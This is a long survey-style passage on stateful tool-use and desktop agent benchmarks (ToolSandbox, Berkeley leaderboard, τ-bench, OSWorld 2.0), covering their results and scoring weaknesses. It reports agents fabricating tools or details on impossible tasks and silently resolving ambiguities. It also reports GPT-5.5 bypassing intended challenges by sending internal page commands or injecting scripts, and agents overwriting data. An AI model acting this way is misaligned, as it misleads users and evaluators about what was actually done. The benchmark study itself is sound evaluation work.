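The 1,032 test cases are less varied than their number suggests, because they appear to be 129 scenarios in eight versions each, and some of the 129 are rewordings of others. Lu and colleagues present the tools in eight ways: with no irrelevant tools, with 3, 10 or all of them, and with four kinds of missing or unhelpful labels, such as "messages_0" as the name of the message tool. Every count in the table is a multiple of eight, and the average of GPT-4o's scores under the eight presentations matches its overall score of 73.0. If each scenario does have eight versions, the state-dependency category has 24 scenarios.

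The extra versions test whether an agent can handle a cluttered or badly labelled set of tools. GPT-4o's score fell only from 75.1 without irrelevant tools to 72.6 with all of them, while Claude 3 Sonnet's fell from 67.2 to 58.8.

### What the 2024 results revealed

Lu and colleagues tested 13 models, all of them now obsolete. Seven are enough to show the main patterns.

| Model (2024) | Overall | Multiple tool calls | State dependency | Insufficient information |
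|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.0 | 80.1 | 84.0 | 42.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 69.2 | 70.0 | 74.5 | 57.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.6 | 73.9 | 82.6 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4 | 64.3 | 69.0 | 69.2 | 33.6 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 63.8 | 66.2 | 84.5 | 44.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.4 | 49.8 | 70.5 | 76.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 29.8 | 9.5 | 19.5 | 76.8 |

On state dependency, GPT-4 scored 13 points below the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Claude 3 Opus scored 10 points below the smaller Claude 3 Sonnet. Lu and colleagues traced this to parallel tool calls, in which a model requests several calls at once. In one attempt, GPT-4 searched for the date of a holiday and got a connection error because the Wi-Fi was off. It then requested calls to turn on the Wi-Fi and repeat the search at the same time. The search failed again because it ran before the Wi-Fi was on.

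A stateless test would miss this error. Both of GPT-4's calls had the right name and inputs, so a program that compared them with the expected calls would accept them. If the holiday search returned the same answer with Wi-Fi on or off, the order of the calls would not matter. Parallel calls might even look like a strength, since they save time when the calls are independent, as when a user wants the weather in two cities. They are a mistake only when one call changes something the other needs.

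ToolSandbox deliberately runs parallel calls in the wrong order whenever they depend on each other. On a real phone, the Wi-Fi might sometimes come on in time. The strict rule removes an element of chance from the score, but it also means that the size of the gap partly reflects the designers' decision. The result also doesn't show that larger models are generally worse at handling state, since GPT-4o scored 84.0. Each figure is based on about 24 distinct scenarios, so the failed trajectories are better evidence than the exact differences.

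Models that did well on complex tasks often tried to complete the insufficient-information tasks too, even though these were impossible, and invented whatever was missing. When GPT-3.5 Turbo had only a tool for searching contacts, for example, it made up another for deleting them. Lu and colleagues found that performance on these tasks tended to fall as performance in the other categories rose.

That pattern has two possible causes, and the scores cannot distinguish between them. Stronger models may be more inclined to guess, but weaker models may also avoid minefields because they rarely make a useful call. Mistral 7B had the highest score on the impossible tasks, 76.8, but scored only 9.5 on tasks with several tool calls. It often treated requests as coding tasks, and Lu and colleagues call its high score a side effect of this. The impossible tasks make up 22% of the test but account for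 more than half of Mistral 7B's overall score of 29.8. OSWorld has a similar loophole for agents that declare every task impossible.

Every model had trouble with times and dates. When asked to set a reminder for next Friday at 5PM, GPT-4 added 6 days and 16 hours to the current time without checking what day it was. Models also settled ambiguities without asking. When a search for Whole Foods returned several branches, GPT-4o attached the reminder to the first one and didn't tell the user.

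### Newer models on ToolSandbox

Unlike scores on OSWorld, ToolSandbox scores have not risen steadily in later results. GPT-4o scored 73.0 on all 1,032 cases in 2024. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (Hwang, Xuan and Kim, 2026) reports scores for newer models on 207 of those cases: 72.4 for GPT-4.1, 70.1 for GPT-5.1, and 72.6 for the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b.

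Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SO-Arena*, report a much higher score for a newer model, GPT-6 Sol, which scored 88 on 78 ToolSandbox scenarios. However, their changes to the test probably made it easier. The model chose each action from a menu, and every scenario began with a complete request, so the model never had to ask the user questions. They also dropped the checks on the wording of the model's final reply and gave full credit to any attempt that reached the goal without touching a minefield.

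The two studies used different models and different cases, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from better models and how much from easier conditions. The original scoring plausibly keeps good agents below 100. A required milestone can penalise an agent that succeeds by an unusual route, and the simulated user also makes mistakes, which the next section examines.

The work of Hwang and colleagues gives a better idea of what still goes wrong, at least in smaller models. They were studying a type of memory that suggests the next tool on the basis of earlier attempts. In one experiment, they replaced its suggestions with the correct tool at every turn. Three open models, which had averaged between 54.5 and 58.8 without any memory, rose only to between 64.3 and 68.2. Hwang and colleagues then classified 138 of the remaining failures by their cause:

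| Cause of failure | Failures |
|---|---|
| The agent skipped a necessary call, often by giving up | 59 |
| The agent gave a tool the wrong inputs | 44 |
| The agent made a call when it should have made none | 22 |
| The agent called a tool before meeting its requirements | 7 |
| The agent chose the wrong tool | 6 |

Finding the right tool was therefore a small part of the problem for these models. The low number of ordering errors is less informative, because an agent given a correct suggestion at each turn also learns which setting to fix first.

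Some of the failures closely resemble those of 2024. In one case, Mistral Small 3.2 tried to turn on the location service and received an error message that this was impossible in low-battery mode. The memory suggested the tool that turns the mode off, but the agent told the user that it could not change the phone's settings. In another case, the same model looked up the current date, which was in September 2026, but then searched for Christmas 2024. It told the user that Christmas was 622 days away, when the right answer was 108.

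Hwang and colleagues also found that agents could do better when told to keep trying the available tools and, if a call failed, to resolve whatever it depended on and retry it. The three models gained between 3 and 7 points, and two of the gains were statistically significant. In 2024, Lu and colleagues had found that asking models to reason in words before acting changed their scores by less than one point. The later instruction may have had a larger effect because it describes how to handle a dependency. Lu and colleagues give every agent the same minimal prompt, so their scores partly depend on whether an agent works this out without a hint.

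### What ToolSandbox leaves out

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their milestones take a lot of work to write. The writer needs detailed knowledge of the tools and must revise the milestones many times, which makes the test hard to enlarge. This is one reason ToolSandbox has 34 tools while the early Berkeley leaderboard had more than a thousand. A larger set of tools would offer more routes to each goal, and the milestones would have to allow for them.

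The minefields have a related weakness, because they cover only the errors that the designers foresaw. Hwang and colleagues found impossible tasks in which the agent followed a bad suggestion to call irrelevant tools and still scored well, because no minefield covered those calls.

Simulated services are also expensive to build. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the payments company PayPal, makes this criticism of several stateful tests and proposes using a language model to simulate the environment while still judging the final state. This could make it cheaper to cover new kinds of work. But the language model has to infer what each call changed, which a database would record, and any mistake can affect the score.

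ToolSandbox also has no timers or other tools that finish their work later and interrupt the agent, and its world state changes only when someone calls a tool. It doesn't require the agent to confirm an important action or verify the user's identity, so an agent that sends a message without checking can score as well as one that asks first. A few tools, such as the weather search, rely on live web services, which makes their results harder to reproduce.

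### Stateful tasks on the Berkeley leaderboard

Like ToolSandbox, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard now includes conversations with several turns, but it scores its tasks differently. Its third version introduced these conversations and a check on the resulting state, according to Salesforce, which has worked with the Berkeley team on an audio version. *TwinCheck* (2026) describes four categories of such tasks in the fourth version, current in 2026, with 200 tasks in each. All four categories build on the same 200 conversations.

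*CAREFUL-Bench* (2026) includes a close examination of the scoring program. The agent works with eight simulated services, including a file system, share trading, travel booking and the controls of a vehicle. For every turn, the task's author has written a list of calls that solves it. The program runs these reference calls in one copy of the services and the agent's calls in another. The agent passes the turn if it meets two conditions:

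- The visible data in the two copies is the same.
- Every result that the reference calls returned also appears among the agent's results so far.

This requires less work than milestones, because the author writes only one solution and does not have to specify an order or a similarity measure. An agent can also look things up as often as it likes, provided that it leaves the data in the right state. But the rule about results still makes success depend partly on the author's route. If the reference calls list the files in a folder before moving one, an agent that moves the right file without listing the folder fails.

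Tolerating errors matters a great deal. *Switchcraft* (2026), a paper on choosing the cheapest suitable model for each request, applied a version of these checks to single turns from the leaderboard. Depending on the model, 12% to 45% of correct turns included at least one failed call. A test that judged only the first call would have counted many of these turns as failures.

The conversations are less flexible than those in ToolSandbox because the user's lines are fixed in advance. This matters most in two of the four categories, where something necessary is missing at first. In one, the leaderboard withholds a tool when the user makes the request, and on the next turn the agent receives a standard notice that it can now use the tool (*Critical-State RL*, 2026). In the other, the user leaves out a detail and supplies it a turn later.

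Under the official instructions, the agent should ask for any missing information, but *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) reports that the scoring program does not check whether it asks. The agent receives the next line of the script whether or not it has asked a question. It loses points for guessing only if the guess leaves the data in the wrong state, so a lucky or harmless guess scores as well as a sensible question. *CAREFUL-Bench* counts 203 turns that are meant to reward asking for information and none that reward asking for permission. ToolSandbox tests this skill more directly, because its simulated user responds to the agent's questions and its minefields can penalise a guess even when it does no damage.

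Scores on ToolSandbox and the Berkeley leaderboard are not comparable, because a Berkeley task counts as correct only if the agent passes every turn, while ToolSandbox gives credit for each milestone. On 160 tasks from the leaderboard's fourth version, Hwang and colleagues measured 49.4% for gpt-oss-120b and 18.1% for Qwen3.6-35B, compared with ToolSandbox scores of 72.6 and 62.6. The lower Berkeley scores do not prove that its tasks are harder. But the gap between the two models is 31 points on the Berkeley tasks and only 10 on ToolSandbox, so partial credit may obscure a large difference in how often each model completes a task.

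The SO-Arena results suggest that longer stateful requests remain difficult for recent models. Li, Dong and colleagues selected 104 opening requests from the Berkeley conversations that involve linked lookups, conditions or several coordinated changes. GPT-6 Sol completed 66% of them, and GLiDE, a much faster model that chooses from the menu without reasoning first, completed 65%. But on mathematics problems at the hardest levels, GPT-6 Sol scored 100% and GLiDE between 30% and 64%. Extra reasoning seems to help far less with these tool tasks than with mathematics, although a menu of ready-made actions may reduce the planning the model has to do.

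## Simulated users in tool-use tests

Customers rarely give every detail of a request at once. An agent handling a refund may have to ask which order the customer means, and the reply determines what the agent should do next. A fixed script, like those in API-Bank and the Berkeley leaderboard, can't adapt to the agent's questions.

People could play the user instead, but this takes a lot of time. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, expected participants to need 35 to 40 minutes for four customer-service conversations. At that pace, four attempts at each of 115 tasks would take around 70 hours, and a developer would have to repeat them for every new version of an agent. Many tests therefore use a language model as the user. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, put the cost of theirs at about six cents per task, less than the agent cost.

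### How ToolSandbox instructs its user

In ToolSandbox, GPT-4o plays the user. Lu and colleagues found that the simplest prompt, which states only the user's goal, led to two kinds of error. First, the model could make up details that the agent asked for but the prompt didn't contain, and it had trouble judging whether the agent had finished because it knew the request but not the expected result. Second, it could fail to follow its instructions when the agent's replies led it astray.

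ToolSandbox adds a "knowledge boundary" and example dialogues to the simulated user's prompt. The knowledge boundary lists what the user knows and doesn't know, and includes part of the expected result. The example dialogues, which the agent never sees, show the model how to play the user. The simulated user ends the conversation when it decides that the agent has completed the task or can't complete it.

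To measure the effect, Lu and colleagues annotated 1,032 trajectories by hand, with GPT-4o as both user and agent.

| Content of the user's prompt | Invented information | Failure to follow instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 12.4% | 6.20% |
| Goal and knowledge boundary | 7.75% | 3.88% |
| Goal, knowledge boundary and example dialogues | 6.97% | 0.77% |

All six percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 129, which appears to be the number of distinct scenarios in ToolSandbox. The number of scenarios in which the simulated user invented information may therefore have fallen from 16 to 9, and the number in which it failed to follow instructions from 8 to 1. If so, the example dialogues eliminated four of the instruction failures but only one case of invented information.

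A simulated user's error can lower or raise the agent's score. If the user should know only a friend's name but makes up a phone number when the agent asks for one, the agent sends the message to that number and misses the final milestone, although it acted sensibly. A user who ends the conversation too early also lowers the score. But a user who mentions that the phone's cellular service is off can raise the score by revealing the problem that the agent was supposed to discover.

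### τ-bench: company rules and repeated attempts

In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the simulated user is a customer who isn't always entitled to what they want. The agent works for an online shop or an airline, with tools for reading and changing the company's database and a written policy that it must follow. In the shop, for example, it has to identify the customer first and get explicit confirmation before changing an order. If a request breaks the policy, the agent should refuse it.

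The test has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In one retail task, the simulated user plays Yusuf Rossi, a customer who wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no full-size, backlit keyboard with clicky switches, he wants to exchange only the thermostat. These details are in the simulated user's prompt. The simulated user receives the agent's messages but has no access to the agent's tool calls or the database, and it ends the conversation with a stop signal.

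The detailed preferences are meant to leave only one correct outcome, so that a program can compare the final database with the expected one. The program also searches the agent's messages for any information the customer requested. This is simpler than writing milestones, but it doesn't check whether the agent followed the whole policy. As in ToolSandbox, an agent that skips the confirmation can score as well as one that asks first.

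Yao and colleagues also introduced a measure of consistency, pass^k, which is the probability that all of $k$ attempts at a task succeed. If an agent makes $n$ attempts at a task and $c$ of them succeed, the estimate for that task is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain only successes. The overall score is the average across tasks:

$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

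Suppose an agent attempts two tasks four times each. It succeeds every time on the first task and twice on the second.

- For pass^1, the two tasks score 4/4 and 2/4, and the average is 0.75.
- For pass^2, there are six ways to choose two attempts out of four. All six pairs succeed on the first task and only one does on the second, so the average of 6/6 and 1/6 is 0.58.
- For pass^4, the first task scores 1 and the second 0, so the average is 0.50.

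As $k$ grows, pass^k falls towards the share of tasks that the agent completes every time. The more common pass@k rises with $k$, because it requires only one success in $k$ attempts. Pass^k matters more to a company whose agent handles the same request thousands of times. In 2024, GPT-4o had a pass^8 below 25% on the retail tasks.

Princeton University's *Benchmark* page on the airline tasks reports known problems in 24 of the original 50, including wrong answer keys and instructions that contradict the policy.

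### τ²-bench: a user who can act

In τ-bench, the user can only talk. A customer who calls a phone company about mobile data that has stopped working also has to follow instructions, such as turning off airplane mode or restarting the phone. Barres and colleagues built τ²-bench around this kind of help. In its new telecom tasks, the agent has 13 tools for a database of the company's records, and the simulated user has 30 for a separate database that holds the state of the customer's phone. An agent that suspects airplane mode must ask the user to check and then explain what to do.

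Barres and colleagues built the tasks by combining small faults. Each fault has a function that creates it, one or more tool calls that fix it, and a check on the result. For airplane mode, the function switches the mode on, the user's tool switches it off, and the check confirms that the phone has service. The combinations produced 2,285 tasks, of which the team selected 114. A program confirmed that each task is solved when all its listed fixes are applied and remains unsolved if any is left out.

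GPT-4.1 completed 74% of retail tasks, 56% of airline tasks and 34% of telecom tasks. To find out how much of the difficulty came from working through another person, the team gave the agent a written summary of the problem and direct control of the phone. When the agent had to work through the user instead, the success rate was 18 points lower for GPT-4.1 and 25 points lower for o4-mini.

Errors by the simulated user, played by GPT-4.1, may account for part of that drop. Two annotators reviewed each of 200 conversations for such errors. They counted an error as critical if it made the task impossible to complete.

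| Tasks | Conversations | Critical errors | Harmless errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 13 (13%) | 34 (34%) |
| Retail | 50 | 6 (12%) | 14 (28%) |
| Telecom | 50 | 3 (6%) | 5 (10%) |

Barres and colleagues credit the lower error rate in telecom to the user's tools. When the agent asks what the phone's status bar shows, the simulated user can call a tool and report the result, so it has less need to improvise. The difference in total errors, 20 in retail against 8 in telecom, supports this explanation, but the difference in critical errors, 6 against 3, is too small to show much.

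Critical errors matter more for pass^k than for a simple success rate. If the simulated user made a critical error in 12% of attempts at every task, independently each time, even a perfect agent would have a pass^1 of 0.88 and a pass^4 of 0.60. A low pass^k can therefore reflect an inconsistent user as well as an inconsistent agent. But the user can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell faster on the telecom tasks than on the airline tasks as $k$ increased, even though its pass^1 was about the same on both and the telecom user made fewer errors.

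The team also gave some telecom users a personality. The "easy" user was a 41-year-old office administrator who follows instructions patiently, and the "hard" one was a 64-year-old retired librarian who finds technology overwhelming. Agents generally did better with the administrator. When the user had no description, they did about as badly as with the librarian or worse, so leaving out the personality does not necessarily make a user easy.

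### τ³-bench: documents and voice

Sierra, the company behind the τ-bench family, released τ³-bench on March 18, 2026. It corrects some of the older tasks and adds two extensions.

In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), the agent has to search company documents, which are also its only way to learn that certain tools exist. Barres reports that the best score rose from 25.5% in March to 37.4% in May.

In *τ-Voice* (2026), the simulated user speaks to the agent aloud. The agent may mishear a name because of background noise, an unfamiliar accent or a poor phone line, and search for the wrong customer. Every two seconds, a language model decides whether the simulated user should interrupt, let the agent speak or briefly acknowledge what it hears with a sound. Sierra reports that the best score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, compared with about 85% for the best models working in text.

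### OSWorld 2.0: a user who waits for questions

XLANG Lab and its collaborators added a simulated user to the desktop test in *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026). The agent starts with a written instruction, as in the first OSWorld. The simulated user speaks only if the agent asks something, and answers only from knowledge the designers wrote for that task. The team validated the simulated user separately from the tasks.

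In one task, the agent fills in nine questionnaires to apply for a visa document and should then notice that the applicant's financial certificate shows $12,000, while the programme costs $18,000. Nothing on the computer resolves the discrepancy, so the agent has to ask the user. XLANG Lab found that agents often guessed in such situations.

The user's limited role leaves it less room to reveal too much or wander off the subject, but also makes for a narrower test of conversation. Only 6 of the 108 tasks are labelled as ones where the agent should contact the user on its own initiative, so even a badly flawed simulated user would have a limited effect on the overall score.

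### Comparisons with real people

*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) found consistent differences between people and the language models that imitate them. Two studies from 2026 used τ-bench to measure how such differences affect an agent's score.

Seshadri and colleagues chose 18 retail tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. They set the levels by running every task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and user. They then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer for the same agent, with about 40 participants in most groups.

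The agent succeeded in 45.2% of conversations with the American participants and 50.0% of those with the simulated user. The differences were larger, and went in both directions, when tasks were grouped by how many of five simulated runs had succeeded. On tasks where the agent had failed in all five, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five, it succeeded with people 39.0% of the time. Across the six groups, the average gap was 15.1 percentage points.

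Some of that gap would appear even if people and simulated users behaved identically, because an agent that failed a task five times partly through bad luck will tend to do better on it in any later round. With only three tasks at each level, one unusual task can also shift the result considerably.

Among real users in the study, the agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks with White Americans who mostly spoke Standard American English, but only 39.4% with Black Americans who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. Differences between countries were not statistically significant. A test with one standard simulated user would not reveal such differences between groups of users.

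In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared human and simulated users on a larger scale. They recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers in τ-bench's 165 tasks, with three different people for each task. They also had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models, at rates of up to 77.8%.

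The transcripts suggest why. In one task, a person playing a customer who wants to return an air purifier typed little more than a name and a postcode, gave further details only when the agent asked, and took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote polite, complete sentences and finished in three turns. Overall, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. People used words such as "please" and "thanks" in 15.3% of their messages, and GPT-4o did so in 49.0%. Zhou and colleagues describe the simulated conversations as an "easy mode" for agents.

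Other researchers had trained four models specifically to imitate users or behave more like people. Agents succeeded less often with these models as users than with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complicated instructions, so a simulated user that makes tasks harder isn't necessarily more realistic.

The human results have weaknesses too. Participants were paid to act out someone else's request, and they could forget part of it or misread it. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with the simulated user. They attributed 62.2% of the failures with people to the user alone, compared with 40.0% of those with the simulated user. Real customers also misunderstand questions, but they are less likely to forget which item they wanted to return. Zhou and colleagues reduced the problem by using another language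 model to remove conversations in which participants had played their roles badly.

Participants considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the scoring program marked as failures. They couldn't see the database, so they may have missed real errors, but the program may also have rejected outcomes that would satisfy a customer.

### Making simulated users less uniform

Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5 mini behave more like a person when simulating a user. On 50 tasks, they told it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration after errors. It became less polite and revealed less at the start, but it expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did. The gap between the agent's success with the simulated user and with people grew from 18 to 29 points.

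When Seshadri and colleagues changed their simulated user's prompt only to make it less polite, the results moved closer to those of speakers of African American Vernacular English and further from those of speakers of Standard American English. Giving the user an Indian name and home city improved the match with Indian participants, but a Kenyan name and home city worsened the match with Kenyans. One prompt is therefore unlikely to represent all users equally well.

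Newer models can at least stick to a description. *AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave models long personal profiles and tested whether one detail affected their choices without a reminder. A model playing a vegan, for instance, had to order a meal without animal products. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, acted in character in 84.7% of tasks. But when the same situation appeared as a survey, a chat, a website and a desktop program, models stayed in character in all four only 37.9% to 64.3% of the time. The test measures how well a model follows a profile, so a model could score well and still not write or react like a real customer.

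### Whether simulated users can rank agents

A test can overstate success rates and still rank the agents correctly if the simulated user they all face raises each agent's rate by the same amount. Zhou and colleagues consider simulation useful for such broad comparisons. Lu and colleagues found that the simulated user in ToolSandbox had a similar error rate with all the agents that performed well, which suggests that its errors don't favour one strong agent over another.

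Real people also vary. When Zhou and colleagues compared their three groups of participants, the agent's success on tasks of similar difficulty differed by an average of 8.1 points between groups. The gap between people and GPT-4o as the user was only slightly larger, at 9.6 points, but for GPT-5.1, a more capable model, it was 17.2. A carefully chosen simulated user can therefore have nearly the same effect on the score as real people, even if it writes quite differently.

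Simulated users could rank agents wrongly if agents differ in how well they cope with difficult users. One agent might excel when the customer explains everything but fail when the customer types three words, while another might do moderately well with both. The first would score higher with a cooperative simulated user but could score lower with real people. The τ²-bench results make such differences plausible, since having to work through a user lowered o4-mini's score by seven points more than GPT-4.1's. Neither of the 2026 studies can show whether this changes the rankings, because each had people talk to only one agent.

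The choice of user model is a more immediate problem for rankings. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks and changed only the model simulating the user. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who tests with Sonnet 4.5 could therefore appear well ahead of a competitor who tests with Sonnet 3.7, even if their agents are equally good.

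Zhou and colleagues propose using simulated users for the full test and people for a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain. Researchers would then report whether the agents' ranking stays the same with human users. This would cost far less than replacing every simulated user with a person.

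## Workspaces with a history and events that arrive mid-task

The original OSWorld prepared only a few files for each task, and nothing in ToolSandbox changes unless someone calls a tool. OSWorld 2.0, which XLANG Lab and its collaborators released in June 2026, fills every task's workspace with a person's files, messages and records, and in a few tasks adds events that occur while the agent is working.

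### How OSWorld 2.0 fills a workspace

In *OSWORLD 2.0*, the agent still works on a real desktop but also uses imitation websites for email, banking, team chat and other services. Annotators built the contents of each workspace around one user, so that names, dates, amounts and earlier messages agree across programs. They adapted real documents where they could and invented records only where privacy or control over the task required it.

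The records in a workspace have to agree for the score to be valid. If a bank charge and a hotel receipt differed by accident, a careful agent might lose points for stopping to ask about it. Designers also have to remove accidental contradictions before they can plant deliberate ones.

About 90% of the 108 tasks came from trained annotators, who learned the software from tutorials and drew on Reddit discussions and their own work. The team also tried three other sources. Interviews with practitioners produced good tasks but took too much effort to scale. Questionnaires produced few usable tasks, because people misjudged how complex a task should be and rarely supplied missing details. A language model proposed many tasks quickly, but their documents were unrealistic and their steps unrelated. The tasks are therefore closer to office work than those of the first OSWorld, but most still come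 from people who studied a profession to write tasks about it.

The tasks are also far longer than those in the first OSWorld. A skilled person needs a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes in the original, and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task. The human time is approximate because two annotators gave each task a range, such as two to five hours, and the team combined the midpoints.

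### A reimbursement claim

In one task, the user has attended NeurIPS, an AI conference, and given a talk at Stanford University. The agent must claim back the registration fee, flights and accommodation through the employer's expense system, using information spread across more than one program.

| Source | What the agent needs from it |
|---|---|
| Reimbursement policy | An account code for each type of expense, and rules for attachments |
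| Email | Receipts for the conference, the flights and two Airbnb stays |
| Bank account | Charges to compare with the receipts |
| An earlier expense report | The user's employee number and cost centre |

XLANG Lab reproduces an attempt that took 493 steps. The agent read the account codes at step 9 but didn't begin the claim form until about step 290, so it had to remember the codes or look them up again. One Airbnb receipt listed four nights at $461.50 each, a service fee of $260.61, taxes of $247.38 and a total of $2,353.99. Only the total belonged in the claim. The agent found the employee number by opening the earlier report, although the instruction said only that the report held the user's "personal particulars". It then wrote a short program to assemble three evidence documents, attached them and submitted the claim.

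The agent earned 0.76 of the available credit. It made small mistakes about the location for the daily allowance and left some images out of the attachments. The attempt counts as a failure under binary completion.

A new email may also change the requirements partway through the task, and the agent then has to revise its plan and recheck entries it has already made. An agent that read the inbox once at the start would file a claim that met only the old requirements.

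### Changed facts and moving screens

OSWorld 2.0 includes two kinds of change that the agent does not cause, and they make different demands on it.

In a purchase-order task, the agent plays an accountant who must apply a manager's rules on budgets and suppliers. While the agent is reading the requests, the manager posts an exception for a camera. Later, she raises the limit for hardware from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier. These messages change the right answer, so the agent must notice them and recheck its finished work, though it does not have to react within seconds.

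In a hotel-booking task, a promotional pop-up drifts around the screen and blocks the search results. The agent takes a screenshot, locates the Close button and clicks, but by then the pop-up has moved. The hotel, the room and the user's wishes stay the same, so a better memory for instructions would not help. The difficulty comes from the delay between the screenshot and the click.

In XLANG Lab's own results, Claude Opus 4.7 got past the pop-up in one attempt. This suggests that the lab overstates the difficulty when it calls some tasks with moving screens structurally impossible for agents that work from screenshots. GPT-5.5 avoided the problem by reading the website's code, finding the internal command that opens the checkout page and sending it directly. It received full marks, but its score is not evidence of how it handles a moving target.

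### The launch results

Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result at launch, completing 20.6% of the tasks in full and earning a partial score of 54.8%. The same model scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified. Newer models score much higher, so the figures below apply only to agents from June 2026. Each agent had 500 steps, and the first three in the table could perform several actions per step.

| Model | Binary completion (%) | Partial score (%) |
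|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6 | 54.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2 | 48.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0 | 49.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3 | 41.5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6 | 22.3 |

Each task has about 27 weighted checkpoints, and the partial score is the average share of them that an agent meets. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.7 on this measure, although it finished fewer tasks. The research group Epoch AI charts binary completion and includes the partial score in its downloadable data.

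Completion fell as the estimated human time rose. XLANG Lab gives the breakdown for four models, which do not include Claude Opus 4.8.

| Human time (minutes) | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 (%) | GPT-5.5 (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (%) | MiniMax M3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | 25 | 20.0 | 24.0 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| 45 to 90 | 21 | 19.0 | 19.0 | 14.3 | 9.5 |
| 90 to 137 | 24 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 8.3 | 4.2 |
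| 137 to 163 | 21 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 9.5 | 0.0 |
| 163 to 360 | 17 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

None of the four models completed any of the 17 longest tasks. For a single model, this is weaker evidence that length matters than it looks, because an agent that completed 14% of tasks regardless of length would still have about an 8% chance of completing none of 17. The steady decline across the groups is more convincing, although some of it follows from the scoring, since longer tasks have more chances to miss a requirement and missing one fails the task.

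Task length only partly explains difficulty. Of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour, only 11.1% were easy for the agents and 44.4% were hard, judged by the agents' average partial score. XLANG Lab attributes this to moving screens and to work with images and video, which people can check at a glance.

### Handled, blocked or untested

Each task has one or more of ten difficulty tags. The table gives two models' partial scores on the tasks with each tag, followed by binary completion in brackets.

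| Difficulty | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 (%) | GPT-5.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining facts from several sources | 46 | 52.9 (13.0) | 52.4 (13.0) |
| Precise visual work | 45 | 43.9 (13.3) | 51.2 (11.1) |
| Inferring facts that the instruction leaves out | 43 | 50.4 (18.6) | 47.3 (14.0) |
| Keeping track of many items | 43 | 52.5 (11.6) | 50.6 (14.0) |
| Resolving conflicting information | 39 | 48.0 (15.4) | 51.4 (20.5) |
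| Editing images, sound, video or 3D models | 30 | 44.0 (13.3) | 47.0 (6.7) |
| Following a tutorial | 22 | 43.2 (9.1) | 37.5 (9.1) |
| Facts that change during the task | 10 | 45.1 (30.0) | 46.2 (30.0) |
| Screens that move | 6 | 36.1 (33.3) | 57.8 (50.0) |
| Asking the user without a prompt | 6 | 52.0 (16.7) | 43.1 (16.7) |

A low score in one row doesn't show that the difficulty caused the failures. An agent might fail the purchase-order task because it damaged the spreadsheet before any new message arrived. XLANG Lab therefore examined the trajectories of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and MiniMax M3, and gave each combination of attempt and difficulty one of three labels:

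- **Handled:** the agent reached the difficulty and dealt with it.
- **Blocked:** the agent reached the difficulty and failed because of it.
- **Untested:** the agent never reached the difficulty, failed for another reason or took a shortcut around it.

The labels considerably change how some scores should be read. GPT-5.5 completed half of the tasks with moving screens, but one of those passes counts as untested. The task was a browser game in which a dinosaur jumps over obstacles, and GPT-5.5 passed it by inserting a program into the page that read the picture and pressed the keys.

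From this analysis, the team concluded that agents are weakest when they must recover or keep track of information that is not in front of them, including unstated facts, long lists of items, conflicting records and changing requirements. The raw scores don't show this pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 scored higher on tasks with many items than on those with precise visual work, and both models scored at least as well on conflicting information as on following a tutorial. The conclusion therefore depends on the labels, which are judgements about why each attempt failed.

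The evidence on changing facts is especially limited because only ten tasks include them. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each completed three of the ten, about twice their overall rate, so these scores don't show that the new messages made tasks harder. Running the same task with and without the message would be a better check. Only six tasks have moving screens. Because both groups are so small, an agent could get much better at handling changing facts or moving screens and barely change its total score.

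### What the agents got wrong

The trajectories show in more detail than the scores how agents failed. In the purchase-order task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying code and overwrote a row it should have left alone. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed a late approval for a software purchase. Other agents read a new message but continued with the old plan.

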